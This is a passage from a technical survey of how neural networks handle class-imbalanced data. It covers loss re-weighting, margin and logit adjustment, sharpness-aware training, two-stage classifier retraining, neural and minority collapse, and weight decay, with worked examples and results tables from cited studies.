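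Of two regularisation methods, which discourage overfitting, L2 (a penalty on the squared size of the parameters) preserved part of the effect of weighting, but dropout (switching off random units during training) did not. Byrd and Lipton attribute the difference to L2 stopping the parameters from growing, which dropout doesn't do. In the example with 101 points, suppose a penalty holds $w$ at 5 and leaves $w_0$ free. The boundary then stays at 0.46 without weighting and at 0 with a weight of 100. With a stronger penalty, the same weight would move the boundary further. Getting a particular correction therefore requires tuning the penalty as well as the weight, although the penalty has nothing to do with class frequencies.

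The example weights also still had an effect after 1,000 epochs in a ResNet with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the averages of each batch. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation. They could not fully explain this, because the final layer's weights grew large even with batch normalisation.

### A loss that keeps the weights' effect

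Wang, Chatterji and colleagues argue that the cause is the exponential tail of cross-entropy and not the network's ability to fit everything. For an example with $m = ys$, they replace the tail with a power:

$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{(m - \beta + 1)^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for } m \ge \beta .$$

For smaller $m$ the loss is an ordinary one. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the tail is $1/m$, so doubling a score only halves the loss. Examples far from the boundary, and their weights, therefore keep some influence. In the example with 101 points, the boundary now settles permanently at 0.65, 0 or −0.65 for weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, so without weights the imbalance also does permanent harm.

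In theory, the weights should be much larger than the imbalance ratio. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues study two-class data with so many dimensions that the classifier can set each training example's score almost independently. With the $1/m$ tail, an example's score is roughly proportional to the cube root of its weight. The weight on rare examples therefore has to be about the cube of the imbalance ratio for them to influence $w$ as much as the common ones do. The test error then goes to zero as the problem grows, provided the classes are far enough apart. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has a balanced error of at least one eighth once the imbalance is strong enough.

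They tested the idea on cats and dogs at a ratio of 10 to 1, training past the point where the network had fitted every image. Test accuracy on a balanced set, in per cent, was as follows:

| Loss | No weights | Weights equal to the ratio | Ratio to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.4 |
| Polynomial tail | 56.4 | 60.4 | 63.0 |

Weights help only when the loss has a polynomial tail, and without weights that loss does worse than cross-entropy. A simpler way to get much of the gain is to use weighted cross-entropy and choose the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which gave 62.5 per cent.

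### Larger margins instead of larger weights

If the final solution depends on margins, a remedy should change the margins. LDAM, which Cao, Wei and colleagues introduced in 2019, subtracts an offset $\Delta_y$ from the correct class's logit during training, with larger offsets for rarer classes. The loss is then

$$\ell = \log\Big[1 + e^{\Delta_y}\sum_{j\neq y} e^{s_j - s_y}\Big] .$$

For a rare example, the correct class's logit must exceed the others by an extra $\Delta_y$ to reach the same loss. Once the network fits the example well, the sum over the other classes in the loss is small, and the loss is about $e^{\Delta_y}$ times ordinary cross-entropy, so the offset acts as a weight. Mor and Carmon point out that LDAM and logit adjustment applied during training both lead back to the max-margin solution if the parameters can grow without bound.

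Dividing the logits avoids this, because the effect then grows along with them. Margin adjustment uses a number $\delta_y$ for each class, larger for rarer classes:

$$\ell = \log \sum_j e^{(s_j - s_y)/\delta_y} .$$

After long training on separable data, the classifier approaches the smallest parameters that satisfy $s_y - s_k \ge \delta_y$ for every training example and every wrong class $k$. If $\delta$ is 4 for a rare class and 1 for a common one, the required margin is four times as large for rare examples. With two classes and an unpenalised bias, this changes only the position of the boundary, as in Lyu and colleagues' analysis, but with more classes it generally also changes the directions of the weight vectors.

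Class-dependent temperature, which comes from research on feature deviation, divides each logit by its own class's number:

$$\ell = \log \sum_j e^{\,s_j/\delta_j - s_y/\delta_y}, \qquad \text{with the limiting condition} \quad \frac{s_y}{\delta_y} - \frac{s_k}{\delta_k} \ge 1 .$$

This condition does not guarantee a correct prediction, although the two losses look alike. Suppose a common example has a logit of 2 for its own class, with $\delta = 1$, and 3 for a rare class, with $\delta = 4$. The left-hand side is $2/1 - 3/4 = 1.25$, so the condition holds even though the network predicts the rare class. With only two classes, the values of $\delta$ do not affect the final boundary.

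After finite training, methods can rank differently than the theory predicts. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues tuned each method and obtained 58.7 per cent with LDAM, 60.2 with class-dependent temperature, 66.9 with the logit-adjusted loss and 67.3 with the polynomial tail. Vector scaling, a loss that combines logit adjustment with class-dependent temperature, reached 69.3 per cent. The logit-adjusted loss should have no advantage in the limit of long training, so these networks were presumably still far from that limit. Tuning mattered as much as the choice of loss, since vector scaling reached only 58.6 per cent with settings from its published range.

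### Where the max-margin solution gets its noise

Mor and Carmon compare these corrections in a model simple enough to give formulas for the errors. Class $y$ has $n_y$ training examples, scattered around a centre $\mu_y$ with variance $1/d$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The centres are perpendicular, and $\|\mu_y\|^2 = \lambda_y/\sqrt{d}$, where $\lambda_y$ is the strength of the class's signal. The number of examples stays fixed while $d$ grows.

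In so many dimensions, any two training examples are nearly perpendicular, and every example ends up exactly at the margin. All examples of a class then contribute equally to the solution. Let $S_y$ be the sum of the feature vectors in class $y$. Without biases, the max-margin weight vectors approach

$$w_y = S_y - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k S_k .$$

The noise in each sum has a squared length of about $n_k$. With two common classes of 500 examples each and two rare ones of 5 each, about 95 per cent of the squared noise in a rare class's weight vector comes from common examples.

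When the classifier compares classes $y$ and $k$, the shared term cancels and leaves $w_y - w_k = S_y - S_k$. A new example of class $y$ has an average lead of $n_y\lambda_y$ over class $k$, in units where the noise has variance $n_y + n_k$. The chance that class $k$ gets the higher score is therefore

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\lambda_y n_y}{\sqrt{n_y + n_k}}\right),$$

where $Q(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $u$. Adding common examples increases the noise without adding to the rare class's signal.

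Margin adjustment replaces each $S_y$ with $\delta_y S_y$. If all signals are equally strong, the best choice is $\delta_y = 1/n_y$, which turns the sums into averages. Logit adjustment after training keeps the noisy weight vectors and moves the boundaries between them. In this model the best adjustment is proportional to $n_y$, not to the usual $\log n_y$. For the four classes above, with every $\lambda_y$ equal to 1, the formulas give these error probabilities:

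| Error between two given classes | Max-margin | Margin adjustment | Logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare example scores higher for a common class | 41% | 1.3% | almost 0 |
| Rare example scores higher for the other rare class | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Common example scores higher for a rare class | almost 0 | 1.3% | almost 0 |

Logit adjustment does so well because the classifier has learned the common signals accurately, and their absence also helps to identify a rare example. None of the corrections helps to distinguish the two rare classes from each other, which have equally little data.

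Whether margin adjustment or logit adjustment works better depends on which classes have the stronger signals. Logit adjustment does better when the signals are equally strong or when larger classes have stronger signals, while margin adjustment often does better when rare classes have the stronger signals. For three or more classes, Mor and Carmon construct very imbalanced cases where the worst-class error of class-dependent temperature stays near 50 per cent for any choice of $\delta$, while margin adjustment brings the error close to zero. Learning biases with plain cross-entropy is worse still, with a worst-class error that approaches 100 per cent as $d$ grows.

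Simulations in 100,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely. Mor and Carmon then took features for CIFAR-10 images from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and fitted a kernel classifier to classes of 5 to 500 images. Class-dependent temperature and plain cross-entropy both did poorly there, while the theoretical settings for the other two methods were close to the best.

When Mor and Carmon fine-tuned the whole CLIP network, the results only partly matched their theory. Class-dependent temperature did about as well as margin adjustment, but was more sensitive to its settings. For logit adjustment, the theoretical setting was slightly better than the usual logarithm with ten classes, but worse in two tests with fewer classes. Mor and Carmon suggest the mismatch arose because they did not train the network for very long and because their theory does not cover changes in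 the features.

### When ordinary training does as well

In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) tested how much special losses add to a carefully tuned training recipe. They trained every method with the same small batches, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images), parameter averaging over time, and label smoothing. The table shows percentage accuracy on balanced test sets after training at an imbalance ratio of 100.

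| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 84.9 | 47.7 |
| Re-weighting | 81.8 | 42.1 |
| Re-sampling | 82.1 | 42.8 |
| LDAM with delayed re-weighting | 84.9 | 47.2 |
| Their modified training methods | 85.9 | 48.0 |

Plain cross-entropy matched LDAM, while re-weighting and re-sampling reduced accuracy. Their own modifications added at most one point.

The weights clearly changed something here. One possible explanation is label smoothing, which keeps the logits from growing without limit. It replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with $1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/C$ and each target of 0 with $\epsilon/C$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 100 classes, the loss on an example is lowest when the correct logit is 6.8 above each of the others, and it rises if the gap grows further. A weight can then have a lasting effect, though not necessarily a good one.

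Heavy weights may make a network overfit the few images that receive them. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared five methods and found that re-weighting and re-sampling clustered the features of rare training images most tightly and had the lowest test accuracy. The differences in clustering were small, so this is only suggestive. Other results also point to overfitting. Augmentation helped rare classes more than common ones. ResNets kept improving with size on balanced data, but on imbalanced data their accuracy on rare classes peaked at about 20 million parameters and then fell.

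More recent results show that the damage grows with the weights. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, trained ResNet-32 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100-LT and obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

| Weights | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 41.6 | 36.8 |
| Inverse class frequency | 47.7 | 38.2 | 25.3 |
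| Inverse square root of frequency | 47.9 | 42.5 | 35.7 |
| Wang, Tong and colleagues' weights | 52.6 | 47.9 | 43.1 |

Full inverse-frequency weights help at a ratio of 50 and cost more than 11 points at 200. The method in the last row sets the weights from the current losses instead. If $L_y$ is the loss of class $y$ and $\bar L$ the average over classes, the weight is

$$\frac{\bar L\,L_y + \alpha}{L_y^2 + \alpha},$$

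where $\alpha$ keeps it close to 1. The aim is to equalise the weighted losses, so a class with an above-average loss gets a weight below 1, the opposite of a push towards fitting the hardest classes. A separate factor raises the weights of classes that appear in few batches. At a ratio of 100, the loss-based weights alone reached 46.7 per cent and the batch factor alone 45.4.

### Flatter minima

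Another form of regularisation looks for parameter values where small changes barely affect the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces the loss $L(\theta)$ with

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|} .$$

At each step, the training program moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. Solutions found this way often generalise better and tend to have wide margins.

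Networks trained with re-weighting or margin losses may particularly need sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) examines the curvature of each class's loss after training with such methods. For minority classes, the parameters had converged to a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Adding SAM helped the network escape and raised minority accuracy by 6.2 per cent over the vector scaling loss alone.

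Because common classes dominate the overall gradient, SAM's uphill step mainly tests how flat the loss is for them. Several methods therefore treat classes differently. *Focal-SAM* (2025) describes one that applies SAM only to tail classes and another that uses larger steps for rarer classes. Its own method aims for similar control with less computation. *From Perturbation Correction to Geometry-Aware Sampling* (2026) warns that applying SAM only to tail classes may make the loss sharper for head classes, and proposes changing how often training samples each class instead.

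Chen and colleagues tested whether the direction of the uphill step matters by splitting the step for each group of classes into a part along the overall gradient and a part perpendicular to it. In their full method on CIFAR-100-LT, the perpendicular part gave 53.2 per cent overall accuracy, ordinary SAM gave 52.1, and the part along the overall gradient gave only 46.4. They also found that, with the earlier method BCL, tail-class features became better separated until epoch 120 and then deteriorated. But flatness cannot replace a correction for class frequency, since the full method barely raised few-shot accuracy when added to plain cross-entropy.

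### Moving the boundary or changing the features

Logit adjustment after training only shifts the decision boundary. Training the final layer with a margin-adjusted loss on fixed features can also change the direction of the layer's weight vectors, but it cannot improve the features. When the same loss trains the whole network, it changes the features too, as do re-weighted losses and LDAM. Augmentation and sharpness-aware training also change the features, usually without explicitly correcting for the class prior.

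Better-arranged features do not guarantee good accuracy on rare classes. Wang, Tong and colleagues found that their weights brought the final layer and the classes' average features closer to a symmetrical arrangement, with all classes equally far apart. On ImageNet-LT, this raised overall accuracy from 44.1 to 46.4 per cent, but few-shot accuracy was only 8.3 per cent. In tests by Zhu, Raman and colleagues, logit adjustment alone, which changes no features, had raised few-shot accuracy to 28.2 per cent.

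## Does the fault lie in the learned features or in the final layer?

Logit adjustment can raise few-shot accuracy without changing the features, so the features must already contain information about rare classes that the original final layer does not use. Some researchers conclude that features learned from skewed data are good enough and only the final layer is biased. Others hold that the skew also damages the features, in which case no final layer could fully correct the errors on rare classes.

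### Training in two stages

Kang and colleagues made the best-known case for blaming the final layer, by training the two parts of the network separately. In the first stage, they trained a whole network on ImageNet-LT in the ordinary way for 90 epochs. They then froze the features and tried four replacements for the final layer:

- Retraining starts the final layer again from random weights and trains it for 10 epochs, drawing examples from every class equally often.
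- Rescaling keeps the direction of each class's weight vector and divides the vector by a power of its length.
- Learned rescaling also keeps the directions, but learns one scaling factor per class from class-balanced samples.
- The nearest-class-mean rule discards the weights and picks the class whose average training features are closest to those of the image.

For ResNeXt-50, a mid-sized image network, test accuracy in per cent was as follows:

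| Final layer | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Nearest class mean | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
| Retrained | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
| Rescaled | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| Learned rescaling | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |

All five rows use the same features. Few-shot accuracy rises by 20 to 23 points, and many-shot accuracy falls by 4 to 9. Simple rescaling achieves the largest few-shot gain and needs no further training. Kang and colleagues arrived at the same value for its one setting whether they used validation images or the training set.

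### Longer weight vectors for larger classes

The idea of rescaling the weight vectors came from measuring their lengths. After ordinary training, classes with more training examples tend to have longer vectors. After retraining with class-balanced samples, the lengths are almost equal, though the few-shot classes have slightly longer vectors.

Length matters because, leaving out the bias (which had a negligible effect here), the logit of class $y$ is

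$$s_y = \|w_y\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_y ,$$

where $\theta_y$ is the angle between the features and the class's weight vector. The factor $\|z\|$ is the same for every class, so a class with a long weight vector can have the highest logit even when the features point closer to another class. Suppose a common class and a rare class have perpendicular weight vectors with lengths 2 and 1. For features that lie between them, the boundary is where $2\cos\theta = \sin\theta$, about 63 degrees from the common class's vector. The rare class gets only the remaining 27 degrees.

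Rescaling divides $w_y$ by $\|w_y\|^{\tau}$, which changes its length from $\|w_y\|$ to $\|w_y\|^{1-\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.7$, the value used for ImageNet-LT, the lengths in the example become 1.23 and 1, and the boundary moves to 51 degrees.

As $\tau$ increases, few-shot accuracy keeps rising and many-shot accuracy keeps falling, so few-shot accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much a new final layer improves the classifier. Overall accuracy on the balanced test set includes both effects, and it rose by 5.0 points with rescaling and 5.5 with learned rescaling.

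### Does balanced sampling give better features?

Kang and colleagues also varied how they sampled the training data in the first stage. When they trained the whole network at once, balanced sampling, which shows every class equally often, raised few-shot accuracy from 7.7 to 15.5 per cent. But when they froze the features and refitted the final layer, the features learned with ordinary sampling gave the highest overall accuracy. Balanced sampling seems to help the final layer but make the features worse.

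Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Starting from the ordinary network, they used class-balanced samples to train different parts of it further:

| Parts trained in the second stage | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Whole network, with steps a tenth as large | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Last block of layers and final layer | 24.5 | 48.9 |
| Final layer only | 27.0 | 49.5 |

A more direct measure of feature quality supports the same conclusion. Fisher's discriminant ratio compares the variation between class averages with the variation within classes, so a higher ratio means that a linear layer can separate the classes more easily. *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem* (Hasegawa and Sato, 2023) reports this ratio for test images from CIFAR-100-LT. The ratio was 42 after training with plain cross-entropy and 24 after training with a loss weighted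 to balance the classes.

Kang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that "data imbalance might not be an issue in learning high-quality representations". They compared different ways of sampling the same imbalanced set of images, and found that ordinary sampling does the least harm. Testing whether imbalance itself harms the features would also require features learned from a balanced dataset of similar size.

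The results on iNaturalist 2018 fit their conclusion better. With a ResNet-50 trained for 200 epochs, rescaling lowered accuracy on many-shot species from 75.7 to 71.1 per cent, but raised it from 66.9 to 68.9 per cent on medium-shot species and from 61.7 to 69.3 per cent on few-shot species. On Places-LT, it raised few-shot accuracy from 8.2 to 31.8 per cent, but that network had already been trained on the full ImageNet dataset, so its good features did not come from skewed data alone.

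### What the remaining gap can tell us

On ImageNet-LT, rescaling reduces the difference between many-shot and few-shot accuracy from 58 to 28 points. This result only puts bounds on the contributions of the final layer and the features. It does not show that the final layer accounts for exactly the 30 points recovered and the features for the remaining 28.

Let $A_0$ be a network's original balanced accuracy, $A_1$ its accuracy after researchers refit the final layer, and $B$ the accuracy of the best possible final layer for the same features. Let $I$ be the best accuracy a network could reach with undamaged features. Then

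$$A_0 \le A_1 \le B \le I .$$

The final layer is responsible for $B - A_0$, which is at least $A_1 - A_0$, or about 5.5 points here. The features are responsible for $I - B$, which is at most $I - A_1$. This upper limit is loose because nobody knows $I$ exactly.

The gap between $A_1$ and $B$ is the error from fitting the final layer to too few examples. *Feature Space Augmentation for Long-Tailed Data* (2020) distinguishes a misplaced boundary, which careful sampling can move, from missing coverage, where the available images do not determine where the boundary should be. Retraining the final layer can fix the first problem but not the second, because a class with five images still has only five in the second stage. It also does not undo feature deviation.

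An experimenter could separate the effects of the features and the final layer with an artificially long-tailed dataset. They would learn the features from the reduced dataset, freeze them, and then restore the deleted images to train a new final layer. With hundreds of images per class, this layer should be close to the best one for those features, so most of the remaining shortfall would come from the features.

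Kang and colleagues offer another argument that the features are sufficient. When they replaced the linear final layer with a deeper classifier, overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell from 49.4 per cent with one layer to 48.0 with two and 47.7 with three. If the features had contained useful information that a linear layer cannot use, extra layers might have extracted it. But extra layers also make it easier to overfit a handful of images, so the test is inconclusive.

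Some of the differences between classes would exist without any imbalance. *Classes Are Not Equal* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found extreme differences in accuracy between classes even on balanced datasets such as ImageNet, and traced them to the features rather than a biased final layer. These differences make a single class's accuracy hard to interpret, though averaging over many classes reduces this problem on ImageNet-LT.

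### Neural collapse on balanced data

To say how skewed data might damage features, it helps to know what features look like without the skew. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a regular pattern that appears when researchers keep training a network on balanced data after it has fitted every example. They called it neural collapse, and it has four parts:

1. The features of all training images in a class shrink to a single point, the class's average.
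2. Measured from their common centre, the class averages have equal lengths and point as far away from one another as possible.
3. Each class's weight vector in the final layer points in the same direction as its average features.
4. The network predicts the class whose average is closest.

There is a limit to how far apart the averages can point. Suppose $C$ vectors of length one have the same cosine $c$ between every pair. The squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)c$, which cannot be negative, so

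$$c \ge -\frac{1}{C-1} .$$

At the limit, the angle is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 for ten and just over 90 for a hundred. This arrangement, called a simplex, leaves the same room for error around each class.

### Minority collapse

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, asked what happens to this pattern when the classes differ in size. Like the model of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, theirs replaces everything below the final layer with a freely adjustable feature vector for each training example. It minimises

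$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(W z_i,\, y_i)$$

subject to two limits on size,

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \|w_k\|^2 \le E_W, \qquad \frac{1}{C}\sum_k \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\|z_i\|^2 \le E_Z ,$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy and the rows of $W$ are the weight vectors $w_k$. The limits stand in for weight decay, another name for the L2 penalty on the parameters. With equal class sizes, Fang and colleagues prove that every best solution shows neural collapse.

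They then split the classes into majority classes, all of one size, and minority classes, all of a smaller size. When they solved the model numerically, the weight vectors of the minority classes moved closer together as the imbalance ratio rose, and became identical above a certain finite ratio. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. They prove that the differences between the minority vectors shrink to zero as the ratio goes to infinity, but not that the vectors become identical at a finite ratio.

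A rough calculation shows why there should be a threshold. Replace the two limits with penalties, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_w\|w_k\|^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_z\|z_k\|^2$ for each class, and start with all minority classes sharing one weight vector and one feature vector. Now try to separate them by adding a small vector $\delta_k$ to the weights and $\eta_k$ to the features of each minority class $k$, in directions that no other class uses and with the $\delta_k$ adding up to zero. The loss on class $k$ falls, and its penalties rise, by about

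$$\pi_k\,\delta_k\cdot\eta_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_w\|\delta_k\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_z\|\eta_k\|^2 .$$

Even with the best choice of $\delta_k$ and $\eta_k$, the gain exceeds the cost only if

$$\pi_k > \sqrt{\lambda_w\lambda_z} .$$

The benefit and harm of the change both depend on the square of its size, so making it smaller does not help. When a minority class's prior is below the threshold, the training objective is better satisfied if the class shares its direction with the other minority classes. Separating the whole minority from the majority still improves the objective at lower priors, because one shared direction serves all the minority classes.

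The calculation also explains why the collapse begins at a lower imbalance ratio when the penalty is stronger, as Fang and colleagues found in real networks. Reducing weight decay raises the threshold but does not remove it, so a rare enough class will still collapse.

To test the prediction, they trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, with three, five or seven of the ten classes as the majority. The minority weight vectors merged as predicted, and for VGG on CIFAR-10 their model very accurately predicted the imbalance ratio at which this happened. In ResNet-18 with seven majority classes, the merging was complete only at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, when each minority class had one or two images left.

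Complete collapse can't explain most of the failures described so far. A network with identical weight vectors for its minority classes gives those classes equal probabilities on every image, so it can't fit even their training images. The networks in Dablain and colleagues' experiments fitted their smallest classes almost completely and still did badly on new images. Partial collapse is a more plausible explanation for those results. Well below the threshold, the angles between minority classes are already smaller than those between majority classes, which leaves less room for error.

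### Why the heaviest oversampling was never best

If the geometry were the whole problem, repairing it should repair test accuracy. Fang and colleagues tried this on FashionMNIST with 6,000 training images in each majority class and six in each minority class. They repeated the minority images 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The table gives test accuracy on the minority classes, in per cent:

| Network | Majority classes | No repetition | Best repetition rate |
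|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.3 | 41.1 |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.3 | 57.2 |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17.0 | 30.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 30.7 | 37.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 34.3 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 7 | 5.5 | 8.1 |

In the layer-peeled model, repeating each minority image 1,000 times is equivalent to having 6,000 different images, so it restores the full simplex. In the real networks, the angles between minority weight vectors grew as the repetition rate rose, but a rate of 1,000 did not give the best test accuracy in any of the six settings.

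Fang and colleagues did not test why. The most likely reason is overfitting, since a thousand copies of six images contain no more variety than the six originals. The layer-peeled model cannot represent overfitting, because it has a free feature vector for each training example and no new examples. Its solution describes only how a network arranges its training images. Wang, Tong and colleagues' result on ImageNet-LT fits this explanation, since a more symmetrical arrangement did not fix the poor accuracy on few-shot classes there either.

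### When the centres of tail classes merge

Fang and colleagues had to find their threshold numerically. *Geometry of Long-Tailed Representation Learning* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula, but for a different loss and a simpler kind of imbalance. The loss is the supervised contrastive loss, which has no final layer. It compares the features of training images directly, and decreases as they become more similar within a class and less similar between classes. In this analysis, one head class has $R$ times as many examples as each of the other $C - 1$ classes, and all feature vectors have length one.

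As $R$ grows, the head class pushes the centres of the tail classes towards the opposite side of the sphere, and so towards one another. They merge completely at about

$$R \approx 12.16\,(C-1) .$$

With three classes, the threshold is about 24. When the class sizes are 500, 50 and 50, the two tail centres are 62 degrees apart, compared with 120 degrees when the sizes are equal. When the sizes are 5,000, 50 and 50, the angle is zero.

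This means the head class must have about twelve times as many examples as all the other classes together, or 92 per cent of the dataset. The largest class in CIFAR-100-LT has less than 5 per cent. The theorem does not cover datasets with many large classes, such as this one, so the tail centres could still crowd together there. The constant 12.16 also assumes a temperature (the number that divides every similarity in the loss) of 1, whereas Yi and colleagues use values as low as 0.1 in their CIFAR experiments. The formula is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the imbalance at which it becomes complete on a real dataset.

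Moving the centres apart again is not enough, because the centre of a few training images may be far from the centre of the class. Yi and colleagues point out that placing the training centres symmetrically can push the true centre of a tail class towards a head class. They therefore generate artificial feature vectors around each centre, so that training reserves a region for the class rather than a few points. For tail classes, they adjust the region's position and size using similar head classes.

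An ablation on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100 tested these steps separately. A network with a logit-adjusted loss reached 50.2 per cent accuracy, and adding the contrastive loss raised this to 51.1. Balancing the classes by repeating existing feature vectors barely helped, giving 51.2 per cent, while generating new ones gave 52.3. As on FashionMNIST, copies did little beyond correcting the class counts. Choosing the regions remains difficult. *Risk-Bounded Distribution Reconstruction*, a more recent method for the two-stage approach, is motivated by the problem that unreliable estimates for tail classes can make the classes harder to separate.

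On ImageNet-LT with ResNeXt-50, Yi and colleagues' full method reached 57.5 per cent accuracy overall and 37.8 per cent on few-shot classes. Its overall accuracy was 8 points higher than Kang and colleagues obtained by rescaling, and its many-shot accuracy was also higher. Better features probably account for some of the difference, but not all of it, because a more recent method in the same comparison that works only on the final layer reached 55.2 per cent overall and 40.2 per cent on few-shot classes. Differences in training recipes between papers can evidently be as large as the effect in question.

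### When features and weights point in different directions

The third part of neural collapse, the match between weight vectors and class averages, can fail even if each set of vectors is well arranged. In *Space Alignment Matters*, Wang, Gao and Xie (2025) measured the angle between weight vectors and class averages in networks trained on long-tailed data and found a persistent mismatch.

They calculate its cost in an idealised case where the class averages and the weight vectors each form a perfect simplex, but one is rotated by an angle $\alpha$ relative to the other. A new example has the average features of its class plus normally distributed noise of size $\sigma$ in every dimension. When $\sigma$ is small, the probability of error behaves like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$, where

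$$\beta \le \cos^2\!\alpha \cdot \frac{C}{4(C-1)} .$$

Rotation by an angle $\alpha$ brings at least one boundary closer to each class average, multiplying the distance between them by $\cos\alpha$ or less. The exponent in the error rate depends on the square of that distance. If perfect alignment would give an error rate of 1 per cent, a 30-degree rotation raises it to roughly $0.01^{0.75}$, or 3 per cent, and a 60-degree rotation raises it to about 32 per cent.

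Wang, Gao and Xie then added a penalty on the angle during training. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, this raised the accuracy of plain cross-entropy from 42.1 to 44.3 per cent, and that of a stronger method from 55.9 to 58.2. The gain for cross-entropy on ImageNet-LT was only half a point. Reversing the penalty to increase the mismatch lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, which supports a causal link.

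But the mismatch was about equally large for head, medium and tail classes. It may well lower accuracy for all of them, and the drop could be largest for tail classes with little room for error, but the angle alone does not explain why rare classes do worse than common ones. Replacing the final layer with a nearest-class-mean rule can also remove much of the mismatch, because the rule uses the class averages themselves. Some of the accuracy that Kang and colleagues recovered by refitting the final layer may therefore come from better alignment rather than from correcting a bias towards large classes.

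### What weight decay does in each stage

Strong weight decay makes rare classes merge in the layer-peeled model, but in practice, careful use of weight decay is one of the more effective simple remedies. Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, tuned weight decay in both stages of two-stage training, using plain cross-entropy for the features and a class-balanced loss for the final layer. Hasegawa and Sato analysed the method and found that weight decay has a different effect in each stage.

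In the first stage, weight decay improves the features. Networks tend to produce features that all point in roughly the same direction, even for different classes. Weight decay makes features from different classes less alike and features from the same class more alike. On CIFAR-100-LT, it raised Fisher's ratio from 42 to 107 for test images and from 128 to about 28,700 for training images, so the training features greatly overstate the improvement on test images.

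Part of the effect comes through the batch normalisation layers, where weight decay reduced the average scaling factor from 1.00 to 0.06. Fixing all the factors at one small value, and applying weight decay only to the convolution layers, gave almost the same test ratio of 105.

Weight decay also makes the average training features of rare classes longer. In Hasegawa and Sato's experiments, the averages for few-shot classes were two to five times as long as those for many-shot classes. The pattern did not appear in test images, another sign that a network represents the rare images it trained on differently from new ones.

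The second stage turns this difference in length into a correction for class size. With the features frozen, it minimises a loss in which each example of class $y$ has a weight $\bar n/n_y$, with $\bar n$ a constant, plus the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\sum_k\|w_k\|^2$. At a minimum, the gradient with respect to $w_k$ is zero, so

$$\lambda w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\bar n}{n_{y_i}}\,\big(t_{ik} - p_{ik}\big)\,z_i ,$$

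where $t_{ik}$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. If the penalty keeps the weights small, every $p_{ik}$ is close to $1/C$. The sum then reduces to class averages:

$$w_k \approx \frac{\bar n}{\lambda n}\Big(\bar z_k - \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \bar z_j\Big) .$$

Neural collapse makes the second term in the brackets vanish, so each weight vector points in the same direction as its class's average features $\bar z_k$. Rare classes get longer weight vectors, the reverse of what Kang and colleagues saw after ordinary training. Hasegawa and Sato describe this as an implicit form of logit adjustment. The effect requires many classes or a high imbalance ratio, and rare classes did not get longer weight vectors on CIFAR-10-LT, which has ten classes.

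If the second stage only adjusts the lengths of the weight vectors, adjusting them directly after training should work just as well. Hasegawa and Sato tested this with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100. In the table below, rescaling sets each weight vector's length according to its class prior, with longer vectors for rarer classes. The fixed layer is a final layer whose weight vectors form a simplex from the start and never change. The last two rows also include a penalty on feature size. Accuracies are in per cent.

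| First stage | Correction of the final layer | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | None | 64.6 | 36.9 | 11.9 | 38.5 |
| Weight decay | None | 75.9 | 45.3 | 13.9 | 46.0 |
| Weight decay | Second training stage | 73.8 | 50.2 | 25.6 | 50.6 |
| Weight decay | Logit adjustment | 70.7 | 45.7 | 30.9 | 49.6 |
| Weight decay | Rescaling | 72.6 | 48.5 | 29.5 | 50.8 |
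| Weight decay, fixed layer | None | 77.9 | 46.8 | 15.3 | 47.6 |
| Weight decay, fixed layer | Rescaling | 74.2 | 52.9 | 29.9 | 53.0 |

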